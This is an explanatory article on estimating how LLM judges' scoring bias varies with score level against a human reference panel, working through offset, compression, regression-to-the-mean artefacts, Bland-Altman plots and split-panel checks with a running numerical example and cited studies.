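# Estimating how LLM judges' scoring bias changes with score level, using a human reference panel

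## What a grader's bias is and what a reference can reveal

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores work such as essays, summaries or another model's answers. Companies and researchers use LLM judges because expert grading is expensive, and they usually pick a judge by how well its scores agree with human ratings of the same items. Most of the common measures of agreement reflect how closely the judge's ranking of the items matches the human ranking. A judge can rank items very well and still score everything too low, or score strong work too low and weak work too high. In cross-calibration, an analyst tries to measure such errors by comparing the judge's scores with those that a small group of trusted people gave the same items.

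In an example from *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026), an AI drafts five summaries of legal cases, and someone who has done paralegal work scores them out of nine, where 7 or more means acceptable. The worker gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A judge puts the summaries in the same order but scores them from 1 to 5, so it would accept none of them, while the worker would accept three. Of the 33 real judge configurations in the study, two put pairs of answers in the workers' order almost equally often (0.595 and 0.596, where guessing would give 0.5), but their average bias differed by 4.4 points.

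Statisticians studied this problem long before language models. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, wrote for doctors deciding whether a new instrument can replace an old one. Thomas Eckes, in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), covered examiners who mark more harshly than their colleagues. Bekerman and Guinness (2022), in *Comparison of CYGNSS and Jason-3 Wind Speed Measurements via Gaussian Processes*, compared satellite measurements of wind speed. The terms differ by field (examiners have "severity", sensors have "offsets"), but the underlying model is nearly the same.

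### The model of a score

A grader is any human or model that scores an item. The reference panel is the small group of trusted human raters whose mean score serves as the reference, and the anchor items are those that both the panel and the judge score.

A score can only be too low compared with something. Here that something is the item's *level*: the score that raters of the panel's kind would give the item if their random errors averaged out. Nobody ever observes a level. The model then splits any grader's score into parts:

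score = level + bias(level) + random error

or, in symbols, S = T + b(T) + e. The function b is the grader's *bias curve*, its expected score minus the level, at each level. (Metrologists use the word slightly differently. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the official vocabulary of measurement, defines measurement bias as the "estimate of a systematic measurement error", so for them bias is the estimate and not the thing estimated.)

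The bias curve can take three forms of increasing freedom.

A grader with a constant offset errs by the same amount on every item: S = a + T + e. An examiner who always takes off one point is an example.

If the expected score is a straight-line function of the item's level T, it equals a + βT, where a is the *offset* and β is the *slope*. The bias is a + (β − 1)T, which changes with the level unless β equals 1. A slope below 1 is called *compression* and means that the grader understates the differences between weak and strong items. The offset of a compressed grader is its bias on a hypothetical item at level zero, so a grader with an offset of +1.5 may well be harsh on the typical item.

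With a curve, b can be any smooth function. Some curvature is hard to avoid on a bounded scale, because no grader can be lenient towards an item that already deserves the top mark.

The table shows one grader of each form. The first two, judge A and judge B, are from the running example below. The third is included only to show a curve.

| Form | Expected score | Bias at level 2 | Bias at level 5 | Bias at level 8 |
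|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset (judge A) | T − 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Straight line (judge B) | 1.5 + 0.6T | +0.7 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| Curve | T − 0.05(T − 2)² | 0.0 | −0.45 | −1.8 |

Judge B and the curved grader have almost the same bias at levels 5 and 8, but at level 2 judge B is lenient and the curved grader is accurate. An analyst whose anchor items were all average or better would struggle to tell them apart.

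Psychometricians have names for the first two forms. Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, write each measure as an intercept plus a loading times the true score plus an error. If only the intercepts and error variances vary across measures, the measures are "essentially tau-equivalent", which is the constant-offset form. If the loadings vary as well, the measures are "congeneric", which is the straight-line form. Widaman and Revelle also fix the true score to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whereas the model above puts it on the panel's scale. This changes the values of the intercepts and loadings, but they still describe the same graders.

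### The running example

If the levels of a collection of items have mean 5 and variance 4, their standard deviation is 2, and levels 2 and 8 are each 1.5 standard deviations from the mean.

The reference panel has two human raters. Neither is biased, but each has random error with variance 2, so their mean score has error variance 2/2 = 1. Judge A scores each item at its level minus 1, and Judge B at 1.5 plus 0.6 times its level, each with added random error of variance 1. All the errors are independent of one another and of the levels. Scores can take any value, to keep the arithmetic simple.

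| Grader | Mean score | Variance of scores | Reliability | Correlation with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel (mean of two raters) | 5.0 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0.80 | – |
| Judge A | 4.0 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Judge B | 4.5 | 0.36 × 4 + 1 = 2.44 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Judge B looks better calibrated on average, scoring half a point too low while judge A scores a full point too low. But judge A is more accurate for strong items. An item at level 8 gets an expected score of 7 from judge A and 6.3 from judge B. The two judges give the same expected score at level 6.25, and judge B is more generous than judge A only below that level. We want a curve of bias across score levels because an average hides these differences.

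### Random error, reliability and shared error

*Random error* is the part of a score that neither the level nor the bias curve explains. A judge that returns the same number every time it reads an essay still has random error in this sense, because it overrates some essays and underrates others of the same level. Averaging ten runs of the judge reduces the variation between runs, but not the error it repeats each time it scores a particular essay.

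*Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences in level. Widaman and Revelle give the standard formula, true-score variance divided by the sum of true-score variance and error variance. In the example, one human rater has a reliability of 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67, and the mean of two raters has a reliability of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Judge B is less reliable than judge A, although their errors are equally large, because compression reduces the variance due to level from 4 to 1.44 without reducing the error. Reliability also depends on the items. If the panel scores essays whose levels vary less, its reliability falls even if the raters don't change.

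A panel can be perfectly reliable and still be too harsh, because reliability compares variances, and an error that is the same on every item has no variance.

*Shared error* is error, apart from the item's level, that two graders make in the same direction on the same item. If a confident tone leads both the judge and the human raters to overrate the same wrong answers, their scores agree for a reason unrelated to quality. The example assumes that errors are independent, so the covariance of 4 between judge A and the panel comes entirely from the levels. Adding a covariance of 0.5 between their errors, with both error variances still at 1, raises the correlation from 0.80 to 0.90 even though judge A has not improved. Independence is therefore a strong assumption.

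### Why correlation misses offset and slope

A correlation compares how two sets of scores vary around their own averages. If a judge takes one point off every item, its average also drops by one point, so each score's distance from the average stays the same. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha*, state the general fact that additive constants do not influence variances and covariances. Judge A's correlation of 0.80 with the panel would therefore be the same if judge A took off three points instead of one.

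Multiplying the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation either, because the covariance and the standard deviation change by the same factor, which cancels. Bland and Altman illustrate this with skinfold calipers, which measure two thicknesses of fat. If each full reading is plotted against half of itself, the points fall on a straight line with slope 2, so the correlation is 1.0 even though the two numbers never agree. Rank-based measures are unaffected by even more changes. Lyu and Thompson show that multiplying all the scores within a task by any positive number and then adding any constant, with both chosen separately for each task, leaves the rankings within each task unchanged. The constants can therefore be chosen to give the tasks any averages.

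Judge B correlates less with the panel than judge A does, 0.69 against 0.80, but we can't attribute the difference to compression from the correlations alone, because noise can also lower a correlation. When errors are independent, the correlation between two graders with straight-line biases equals the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A judge's reliability depends on its slope and error only through the ratio of the squared slope to the error variance. A judge with slope 1 and error variance 2.78 would therefore have the same reliability as judge B, 0.59, and the same correlation with the panel, even though it has no compression and more noise, while judge B has a lot of compression. These two problems need quite different remedies, and we can't choose between them from the correlation.

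As Bland and Altman point out, correlation also depends on the spread of the items, which is not a property of the judge. If the levels in the example had variance 1 instead of 4, judge A's correlation with the panel would fall to 0.50, even though the one-point offset and the errors stayed the same.

Human graders' scores can correlate well even when one grader is biased relative to the other. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) gives an example in which two raters' scores have a rank correlation of 0.93 and only a negligible systematic difference. In a modified version of the same data, one rater scores low cases too high and high cases too low relative to the other, and the correlation is 0.94. Eckes reports that two trained examiners marked the same 21 German essays on a four-level scale, with a moderately good correlation of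 0.66. They gave the same mark to only five essays, and the same examiner was more lenient on the other 16. LLM judges show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 LLM essay graders. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their severity spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

### What a comparison can identify

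If correlation will not do, the natural alternative is to subtract. The *paired difference* is the judge's score minus the panel's score on the same item. Under the model it equals

b(judge) − b(panel) + e(judge) − e(panel),

with both biases taken at the item's level. The level itself has dropped out. This is very convenient, since nobody knows the level, but it comes at a price. Only the difference between the two biases is left, and no number of further items will separate them.

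To see why, suppose that every level in the example is really 2 points lower than stated, and that the panel and both judges are all 2 points more lenient. Every score anyone could observe stays the same, so no statistical method can distinguish the two cases. Rajan (2022), in *On the choice of reference in offset calibration*, proves the equivalent result for a network of sensors that all measure one signal. There is at least one equation too few to determine the offsets uniquely, and the analyst has to supply the missing one by convention.

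One convention sets a chosen grader's offset to zero. Another sets the average offset to zero, as Eckes does when he centres the examiners' severities to make his model identifiable. The two conventions give the following results for an item at level 5 in the example.

| Reference | Bias of panel | Bias of judge A | Bias of judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Judge A | +1.0 | 0 | +0.5 |
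| Average of all three | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Judge B is harsh, lenient or exactly right, depending on the row, but the gap between judges A and B is half a point in every row. Sunkavalli found the same with real graders. Measuring severity from the centre of the judges instead of from the human scores shifted the zero point but did not change the order of the judges or the 219-point spread.

The average has a statistical advantage. Rajan shows that, for N sensors with K measurements each and equal noise of variance σ², the lowest achievable total variance of the estimated offsets is 2σ²(N − 1)/K when a single sensor is the reference, and half that when the average is. A single reference's noise enters every comparison made with it. It is also what Rajan calls a single point of failure, because any offset it has affects all the results without being detected.

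For LLM judges, however, the average is a poor reference. It helps only if the graders' errors roughly cancel, but 29 of Lyu and Thompson's 33 judge configurations scored below the human workers on average. A reference built from such judges would share their harshness, so most of them would look fair against it. A human panel is at least separate from the judges whose errors are being estimated.

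Using the panel as the reference defines the panel's bias as zero at every score level. Whether a judge's bias is constant across levels therefore depends on the panel as well as the judge. Suppose an item has the value U on some better standard, and the panel compresses that scale, so that its expected score is 1 + 0.8U. Judge A, which always scores one point below the panel, then has an expected score of 0.8U. Its offset from the panel is constant, but its slope against the better standard is 0.8, so by that standard it grows harsher as the work gets better.

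Bland and Altman distinguish calibration, where an instrument measures known quantities or is compared with a highly accurate method, from the comparison of two methods when neither is unequivocally correct. Comparing essay scores with a human panel's is the second kind of exercise, even if the panel is called a reference. Agreement within the panel does not change this, because two examiners of equal severity will agree with each other whether or not they are right, which Eckes calls the agreement–accuracy paradox.

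The choice of panel can matter a great deal. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups, three experts and five crowdworkers, who had all rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge correlated with the experts at 0.55 and with the crowdworkers at 0.04. The crowdworkers were consistently measuring something different from the experts, since each crowdworker predicted the rest of their group at about 0.62, and the reliability of the two panels' mean coherence ratings was 0.79 and 0.83. The experts had also followed a different procedure, with a second round in which they could see each other's first scores, so "the panel" here has to include the instructions and the protocol as well as the people. This gap is worse than a difference in offset or slope, because if two panels barely correlate, a score level on one does not correspond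 to a level on the other, and no bias curve can convert between them.

A milder version of the problem arises when one group of people rates twice. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that, on some of its measures, a correction fitted to one round of human evaluation would change if the analyst used the other round. Kessel and Hewison (2010), in *Common Reference Channels for Metrological Comparability*, argue from satellite practice that the choice of reference should depend on how the calibrated data will be used. The same seems right for LLM judges. An analyst who wants to estimate how this panel would have scored items it has no time to read needs the judge's bias relative to the panel, and the panel's own distance from some ideal standard does not matter. That standard does matter for a claim that 60 per cent of a model's answers are good enough, because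 the claim depends on what the panel counts as "good enough".

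## Paired differences and the false slope that a noisy panel produces

The simplest way to estimate a judge's bias relative to a panel is to average the paired differences over the anchor items. The random errors have mean zero, so with enough items judge A's average comes close to −1, its true offset.

The precision of the average difference depends on how much the differences vary. Judge A's error and the panel's error are independent and each has variance 1, so the differences have variance 2. The standard error of their average is the square root of 2/n, where n is the number of anchor items, or 0.20 for 50 items and 0.14 for 100. With 50 items, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.4 points on either side of the estimate, which is narrow enough to establish that judge A is harsh.

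A precise average gives little information about individual items. For these, Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, recommend "95% limits of agreement", the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. Judge A's limits are −3.8 and +1.8, and more anchor items would not narrow them. The panel's error also widens the limits, so even a judge that scored every item exactly one point below its level would have limits about two points on either side of −1. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), an LLM rated the relevance of documents about 0.28 points higher than people did on average, but the limits ran from about −2.1 to 1.62.

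The average difference also depends on which items the analyst picked. Judge B's average difference is −0.5 when the anchor items have a mean level of 5, but it would be −1.3 if the mean were 7 and +0.3 if it were 3. An offset estimated on one set of items can therefore have the wrong sign for another.

To find out whether the bias varies with score level, an analyst can plot each item's paired difference against its level and look for a trend. (The vertical axis must show differences between scores. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses the same kind of plot for agreement coefficients, with one point per search query. A gap there means that the model agrees with people less well than they agree with each other, whether or not it scores harshly.) However, nobody observes the levels needed for the horizontal axis.

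### Why the differences slope downwards

Using the panel's score in place of the level, because the panel is the reference, produces a false slope. Judge A's differences fall by 0.20 for each point of the panel's score, even though judge A's bias is −1 at every level.

The cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of items picked for an extreme noisy score to score less extremely when measured again. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts that Francis Galton described it over a century ago, after finding that tall parents have children who are shorter than they are, on average.

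Some of the items that the panel scored 8 are at level 8. Others are at level 7 and the raters overrated them by a point, or at level 9 and the raters underrated them by a point. Levels centre on 5, so level 7 is more common than level 9, and the overrated items outnumber the underrated ones. If levels and errors follow normal distributions, the average level of the items scored 8 is 7.4. Judge A takes off its usual point and gives them 6.4 on average, so the average difference is 6.4 − 8 = −1.6. One point of that is the judge's bias, and the other 0.6 is the panel's error.

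| Panel's score | Average level of those items | Judge A: average difference | Judge A: true bias at a level equal to the panel's score | Judge B: average difference | Judge B: true bias at a level equal to the panel's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +1.06 | +0.7 |
| 5 | 5.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 7.4 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −2.06 | −1.7 |

The size of the false slope follows from the model. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of the two plotted quantities divided by the variance of the horizontal one. Write J and P for the judge's and the panel's scores, T for the level, and e(J) and e(P) for the two errors. For judge A,

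J − P = −1 + e(J) − e(P), and P = T + e(P).

The only term in both expressions is the panel's error, with a minus sign in the first and a plus sign in the second, so their covariance is minus the variance of that error, or −1. The panel's scores have variance 5, so the slope is −1/5 = −0.20. Since 1/5 is the share of the panel's variance that comes from error, the false slope is always −(1 − panel reliability).

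If the judge's slope β differs from 1, the difference also contains (β − 1)T, and the slope of the plotted line becomes

(β − 1) × reliability − (1 − reliability).

An unreliable panel thus shrinks the real trend and adds a false one. For judge B, the real trend of −0.40 shrinks to −0.32, and the false trend of −0.20 brings the total to −0.52. The false trend is always in the direction of compression. A judge with a slope of 1.25, which exaggerates the differences between weak and strong work, would produce a flat plot against this panel.

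Adding anchor items does not remove the false slope, because the estimate converges to −0.20 instead of 0 as its standard error shrinks. The standard error is about 0.08 with 50 items and 0.06 with 100, so a careful analyst with 100 items would usually report a statistically significant trend that does not exist. Using ten raters of the same quality would reduce the false slope to about −0.05. A narrower range of item levels would make it steeper. If the levels had variance 1 instead of 4, the two-rater panel's reliability would be 0.5 and the false slope −0.50.

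Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, demonstrate the problem by simulating 100 true values and making two measurements of each, X and Y, with independent random errors. Neither measurement was biased, yet the difference Y − X had a correlation of −0.31 with X (P = 0.002). They also criticise a medical study that compared magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) with arthrography, an older X-ray technique. The study treated arthrography as the standard and concluded that MRI overestimates small measurements and underestimates large ones. The differences would tend to follow this pattern even if neither method had such a bias. Similarly, when essays are sorted by their human scores, an LLM judge will tend to look too generous to the weak ones and too harsh on the strong ones even if it has no such bias.

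Putting the judge's own score on the horizontal axis reverses the false slope instead of removing it. Judge A's differences now slope upwards by 0.20, because the judge's error appears on both axes with a plus sign. For judge B, this false upward slope almost exactly cancels the real compression, leaving a slope of +0.02, so a badly compressed judge appears to have a constant bias. In their 1995 paper, Bland and Altman found slopes in both directions in one real data set, the blood pressures of 200 people measured at the finger and at the arm. The difference, finger minus arm, had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading and +0.44 with the finger reading, both statistically significant.

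### Plotting against the average of the two scores

Bland and Altman's remedy is to plot the difference against the average of the two measurements. Because the average contains half of each error, the judge's error raises the covariance between difference and average by half the variance of that error, and the panel's error lowers it by half the variance of its own. The two effects cancel if the variances are equal, and Judge A's plot is then correctly flat. In the 2003 simulated data, the correlation with the average was −0.06, which is consistent with zero. Bekerman and Guinness used the same plot for their satellite wind speeds to partly avoid regression to the mean.

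The cancellation fails when the error variances differ. If judge A's error variance were 0.25 instead of 1, the slope would be −0.087, and a judge with no compression would appear to have a little. Taffé (2018), in *Effective plots to assess bias and precision in method comparison studies*, derives the general formula. For an unbiased panel it becomes

slope = 2[(β² − 1)V(T) + V(J) − V(P)] / [(β + 1)²V(T) + V(J) + V(P)],

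where V(T) is the variance of the levels and V(J) and V(P) are the two error variances. The numerator adds the effect of compression to the effect of unequal errors, and the plot shows only the total. The two can even cancel. A judge with judge B's slope of 0.6 and an error variance of 3.56 would have a flat plot.

Judge B's estimated slope is −0.42, which is close to the true −0.40 only by accident. Without random error in the judge's or the panel's scores, the slope would be −0.50, because the average of the two scores rises by only 0.8 points when the level rises by one.

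Taffé produced both kinds of mistake in one simulation. The new method had an offset of −4 and a slope of 1.2, and the reference's random errors were twice as large as the new method's. The line on the average plot suggested no bias. After Taffé corrected the new method's scores to remove the bias, the line on the redrawn plot sloped.

*The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* suggests examining the variances of the two measures as a precaution before using the plot. This will show that the variances differ but not why. Judge A, which does not compress its scores, has an error variance of 0.25, a score variance of 4.25 and a plot slope of −0.087. A judge that does compress its scores, with a slope of 0.90 and an error variance of 1, has the same score variance and almost the same plot slope, −0.091.

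Bland and Altman expected unequal errors to matter only when one method has considerably more error than the other, and they advised measuring each subject at least twice with each method to check whether it does. That works for a blood pressure cuff, but an error variance estimated from an LLM judge's reruns will be too small, perhaps far too small, because it misses the errors that the judge repeats.

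A very precise reference causes a different failure, in which the average plot can hide real compression. Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022), in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two…*, simulated a reference with almost no error and a new method with a slope of 0.75. The average plot implied a slope of 0.99, or almost no compression. A plain regression on the reference gave 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.67 to 0.91. They recommend that regression when the variance of the true values is at least 100 times the reference's error variance. In the running example, a panel would need 50 raters to meet that threshold.

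This seems to contradict Bland and Altman, who call the average plot "almost always preferable", but their pair of measurements differs from this one. Plotting against the panel produces a false slope because of the panel's error alone, while plotting against the average produces one because of the difference between the panel's error and the judge's. For judge A and a panel of six raters, the two false slopes happen to be equal in size, −0.077 against the panel and +0.077 against the average. The average is the better choice with fewer raters, and the panel is better with more.

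*Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses* (Hopkins, 2004) recommends replacing the average plot with a regression of the reference on the instrument. For judge A, that regression has a slope of 0.8. This slope is right for predicting the panel's score from the judge's, but anyone who used it to describe how the judge's bias changes with score level would again find a trend that doesn't exist.

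### Splitting the panel

When the conditions for both plots fail, Taffé and colleagues conclude that the analyst needs repeated measurements from at least one method. Medical studies sometimes collect them on purpose. In the blood pressure data from Bland and Altman's 1999 paper, which Taffé reanalyses, two observers and a machine each took three readings from 85 people. A panel of two raters already gives two human measurements of each item, if the individual scores have been kept and not just their mean.

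The false slope arises because the same panel errors affect both an item's position on the horizontal axis and the difference between the judge's and panel's scores. To separate these effects, the analyst sorts the items by rater 1's score and compares the judge with rater 2 alone. Rater 1's errors still affect which items land in the top group, but they don't affect rater 2's scores, so rater 2's average for the group is a fair estimate of the group's average level. Sunkavalli ran this check on English essays that two trained raters had each scored.

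| Rater 1's score | Rater 2's average | Judge A's average | Judge A minus rater 2 | Judge B's average | Judge B minus rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.3 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 | 5.7 | −1.3 |

Judge A's slope is now 0, which is correct. Judge B's difference falls by 1.6 points as rater 1's score rises by 6, a slope of −0.267, which has the right sign but is too shallow. The items that rater 1 scored 8 have an average level of 7, where judge B's bias is −1.3, so the check assigns the correct bias to level 8 instead of level 7. Rater 1's scores span six points, but the average levels span only four. The ratio, 4/6 or 0.667, is the reliability of a single rater, and dividing −0.267 by it gives the true slope, −0.40. (This division is also a general way to estimate the slope, as a later section explains.) The divisor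 is one rater's reliability, not the panel's 0.80, because only rater 1's scores were used to sort the items. An analyst who only wants to know whether the bias varies can skip the division, since a zero slope stays zero.

Splitting the raters loses some precision, because one rater is noisier than the mean of two. With 100 items, the standard error of judge A's slope is about 0.07. Swapping the raters' roles and averaging the two results reduces it to about 0.06. Swapping also guards against one rater's scoring habits. If rater 2 spreads scores more widely than rater 1, every judge will look compressed when measured against rater 2. For judge B, a single split of 100 items gives a corrected slope of −0.40 with a standard error of about 0.11, even if we know the reliability exactly. This shows that judge B is compressed, but it is too imprecise to tell whether the bias falls by 0.2 or 0.6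 points per level.

An analyst can measure the false slope in their own data with a placebo test that treats a human rater as the judge. The test subtracts rater 1's score from rater 2's and plots the difference against rater 1's score. Neither rater in the example is biased, yet the slope is −0.33, or −(1 − 0.667). Judge A's slope against rater 1 is also −0.33, so there is no sign that its bias varies. Judge B's slope is steeper, at −0.60.

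Subtracting the placebo slope from judge B's slope gives −0.27, exactly the split-panel result. The two match because both differences contain rater 1's score, which cancels and leaves the judge minus rater 2. The placebo therefore cannot independently confirm the split-panel check. It does provide the divisor, because adding 1 to the placebo slope of −0.33 gives the single-rater reliability of 0.667.

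The sign of the placebo slope depends on the order of subtraction. Sunkavalli's placebo slopes were positive on the essay sets where the judges' slopes were negative. Regression to the mean would produce positive slopes there if rater 2's score was subtracted from rater 1's, so the opposite signs are not further evidence of compression. With a third rater, the analyst can run a better placebo by sorting by rater 1's score and subtracting rater 3's score from rater 2's. The plot should be flat if the raters use the scale in the same way.

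The split-panel check works only if rater 1's errors are independent of rater 2's and of the judge's. If the two raters' errors had a covariance of 0.5, perhaps because elegant handwriting impresses both, sorting by rater 1's scores would again select items that rater 2 overrates, and judge A would get a false slope of −0.08. Raters should at least score without seeing each other's marks, so an analyst splitting the expert panel in Narayanan's comparison should use its first round of scores.

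## Whether LLM judges' bias really changes with score level

Random error in the panel's scores can make a judge's bias appear to change with score level when it doesn't, but it can't create a false average bias. Many studies show that LLM judges score too low or too high on average, but few show that this bias changes with score level, because most studies sort the items by the same noisy human scores that they compare the judge with.

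### Average bias

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit tests 12 LLM judges from four providers on 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 are English essays from ASAP, a public collection, with 350 from each of four sets. Each judge scored each essay three times, except that one judge missed the English essays because its provider had withdrawn it. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

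On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Meta's Llama 3.3, scored 30 points above the human scores on average, and the harshest, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below them. This is the 219-point spread mentioned in the first section (95 per cent interval 212 to 226). An ENEM score is the sum of five marks that move in steps of 40, so the two judges differed by more than one step per mark on average. The harshest judge still had a slightly higher correlation with the human scores (0.53) than the most lenient one (0.50).

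On the English essays, all 11 remaining judges scored below the two trained raters on all four sets. The most lenient and harshest judges differed by 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, depending on the set, while the two raters' averages differed by 1 per cent or less. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with the gap between two people is a little unfair, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' severities still varied about 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

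Lyu and Thompson found the same with workplace tasks. Their judges scored AI responses on a nine-point scale, and people with experience in the relevant occupation had already rated the same responses. On the 4,501 ratings in the test set, all 33 judge configurations had an average bias statistically distinguishable from zero. The median bias was −1.18 points, and the extremes were −3.23 for Claude Opus 4.7 and +1.24 for a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen. The eight configurations they checked on a second set of tasks and workers had nearly the same biases.

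These biases matter because the workers' average rating, 6.97, is almost exactly at the threshold of 7 for acceptable work. The workers accepted 61.1 per cent of the responses. The judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 per cent, with a median of 43.9. Noise in the workers' ratings could distort their acceptance rate somewhat, but it doesn't affect the range among the judges, who all scored the same responses.

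The judges' ability to put responses in order was modest and was a poor guide to their bias. Twenty-five of the 33 ordered at least 60 per cent of pairs as the workers did, with ties counting as half, and the best of those that covered the whole test set reached 65.8 per cent. A simple statistical model trained on the workers' ratings, using only which words a response contains, reached 64.3 per cent. When Lyu and Thompson chose a judge by its ordering on half of the tasks, its acceptance rate on the other half was wrong by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 points when they chose the judge by its acceptance rate instead.

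*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) covers more kinds of text. It compares three LLMs and two settings of Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted score instead of writing text, on seven collections of essays, dialogues and answers to questions. The judges' scores were on average lower than the human scores in 31 of the 35 combinations of judge and collection. The largest biases were on ELLIPSE, a set of 258 essays by learners of English, scored from 1 to 5 on six traits such as grammar and vocabulary. The three LLMs scored these essays 0.77 to 1.28 levels too low on average. About 0.23 of that is because the researchers rounded up when the average of the two human ratings fell half-way between levels. Adding one level to every LLM score raised the share of exact matches with the human label from 13–30 per cent to 47–60 per cent, compared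 with 51 per cent between the two human raters.

LLM judges are usually too harsh, but a model's severity can depend on how it is asked to score. Lyu and Thompson's fine-tuned Qwen judge was 1.21 points too lenient when it scored responses one at a time, but 0.65 points too harsh when it saw all the responses to a task together, along with some scored examples. When Sunkavalli asked the judges for a single overall score on some of the Portuguese essays instead of five separate marks, their severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge.

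The range of the scale can also affect how closely LLM judges agree with people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 people and six LLM judges score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Each group's average was highly reliable on every scale, but the two averages agreed best on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale. An estimate of bias therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt and scale, and analysts should repeat it if they change either.

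### Weak and strong essays

Sunkavalli sorted the Portuguese essays by their human scores. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. This 278-point drop in bias looks like severe compression.

Noise in the human scores could account for much of the 278-point fall. The scores come from websites that mark practice essays, and the collection has only one set of marks per essay, so nobody can calculate their reliability. They have a standard deviation of about 180 points, which puts the averages of the top and bottom fifths about 500 points apart. On the English sets, the correlation between the two trained raters, which estimates the reliability of one rater, was between 0.62 and 0.77. If the website scores are equally reliable, judges with no compression would show a fall of roughly 115 to 190 points. If the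 reliability were 0.45, they would show the entire 278-point fall. Sunkavalli therefore treats the raw figures as upper bounds.

Sunkavalli could run the split-panel check on the English essays, which each have two independent human scores. In the table, a negative slope means the judges become harsher as the essays get better. The average severities are means across the 11 judges.

| English essay set | Judges' average severity, as a share of the scale | Median slope in the split-panel check | Result |
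|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | −24% | −0.72 on a 5-point range | Compression, all 11 judges |
| Set 2 | −14% | – | No compression |
| Set 7 | −31% | −3.28 on a 12-point range | Compression, all 11 judges |
| Set 8 | −8% | +2.04 on a 25-point range | The reverse of compression |

The slopes on sets 1 and 7 are the best evidence so far that LLM judges can compress a scale, because regression to the mean cannot produce these slopes if the raters' errors are independent. Dividing the slopes by a single rater's reliability (0.62 to 0.77 here) would make them 1.3 to 1.6 times as steep.

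However, this analysis was exploratory, and Sunkavalli had not fixed it in advance. The agreement of 11 judges is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every comparison on a set uses the same two raters, and a quirk in how either of them used the scale would tilt all 11 slopes together. Shared errors could also explain the reversal on set 8, which consists of long narratives. If rater 1 and the judges overrated the same essays, perhaps because they were long, the slopes would tilt upwards.

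The judges were also harshest overall on the two sets with compression. The bottom of the scale may explain the link, because a judge that scores essays too low by 30 per cent of the scale on average cannot take that much off an essay already near the bottom, so it must take more off the better ones. If so, the compression is partly a by-product of the average bias, and a prompt that made the judge more lenient might reduce both. Four sets are too few to establish this, and the explanation doesn't account for the slope on set 8 being positive instead of zero.

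### Learner essays and the right yardstick

Rao and Callison-Burch measured compression differently, by regressing each judge's score on the human label. On the ELLIPSE essays, the slopes ranged from 0.29 to 0.44, so a judge's score rose by less than half a level for each one-level rise in the human label.

Even a judge that didn't compress its scores would have a slope below 1 here, because the label contains the raters' random errors. The researchers therefore also regressed one rater's score on the other's and got a slope of 0.50. This is a much better benchmark than 1, since it shows how far noise alone flattens the line when people score the same essays. But 0.50 is still too low, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out, because the judges' slopes are measured against the average of two raters, which is less noisy than a single rating.

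In the running example, neither the raters nor judge A compresses the scale, yet regressing one rater on the other gives a slope of 0.67, and regressing judge A on the mean of the two raters gives 0.80. An analyst who took 0.67 as the standard would pass a judge whose true slope was only 0.83, because that judge's slope on the two-rater mean would also be about 0.67 (0.83 × 0.80).

The judges' slopes should be compared with the reliability of the two-rater average. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of two has a reliability of 2r/(1 + r), provided that their errors are independent and equally large. For r = 0.50, this gives 0.67. Dividing the judges' slopes by 0.67 puts their true slopes between about 0.43 and 0.66, ignoring the effect of rounding the labels.

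| | Slope against the two-rater label | Slope after allowing for panel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no compression | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Least compressed judge (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Most compressed judge (one setting of Jev) | 0.29 | 0.43 |

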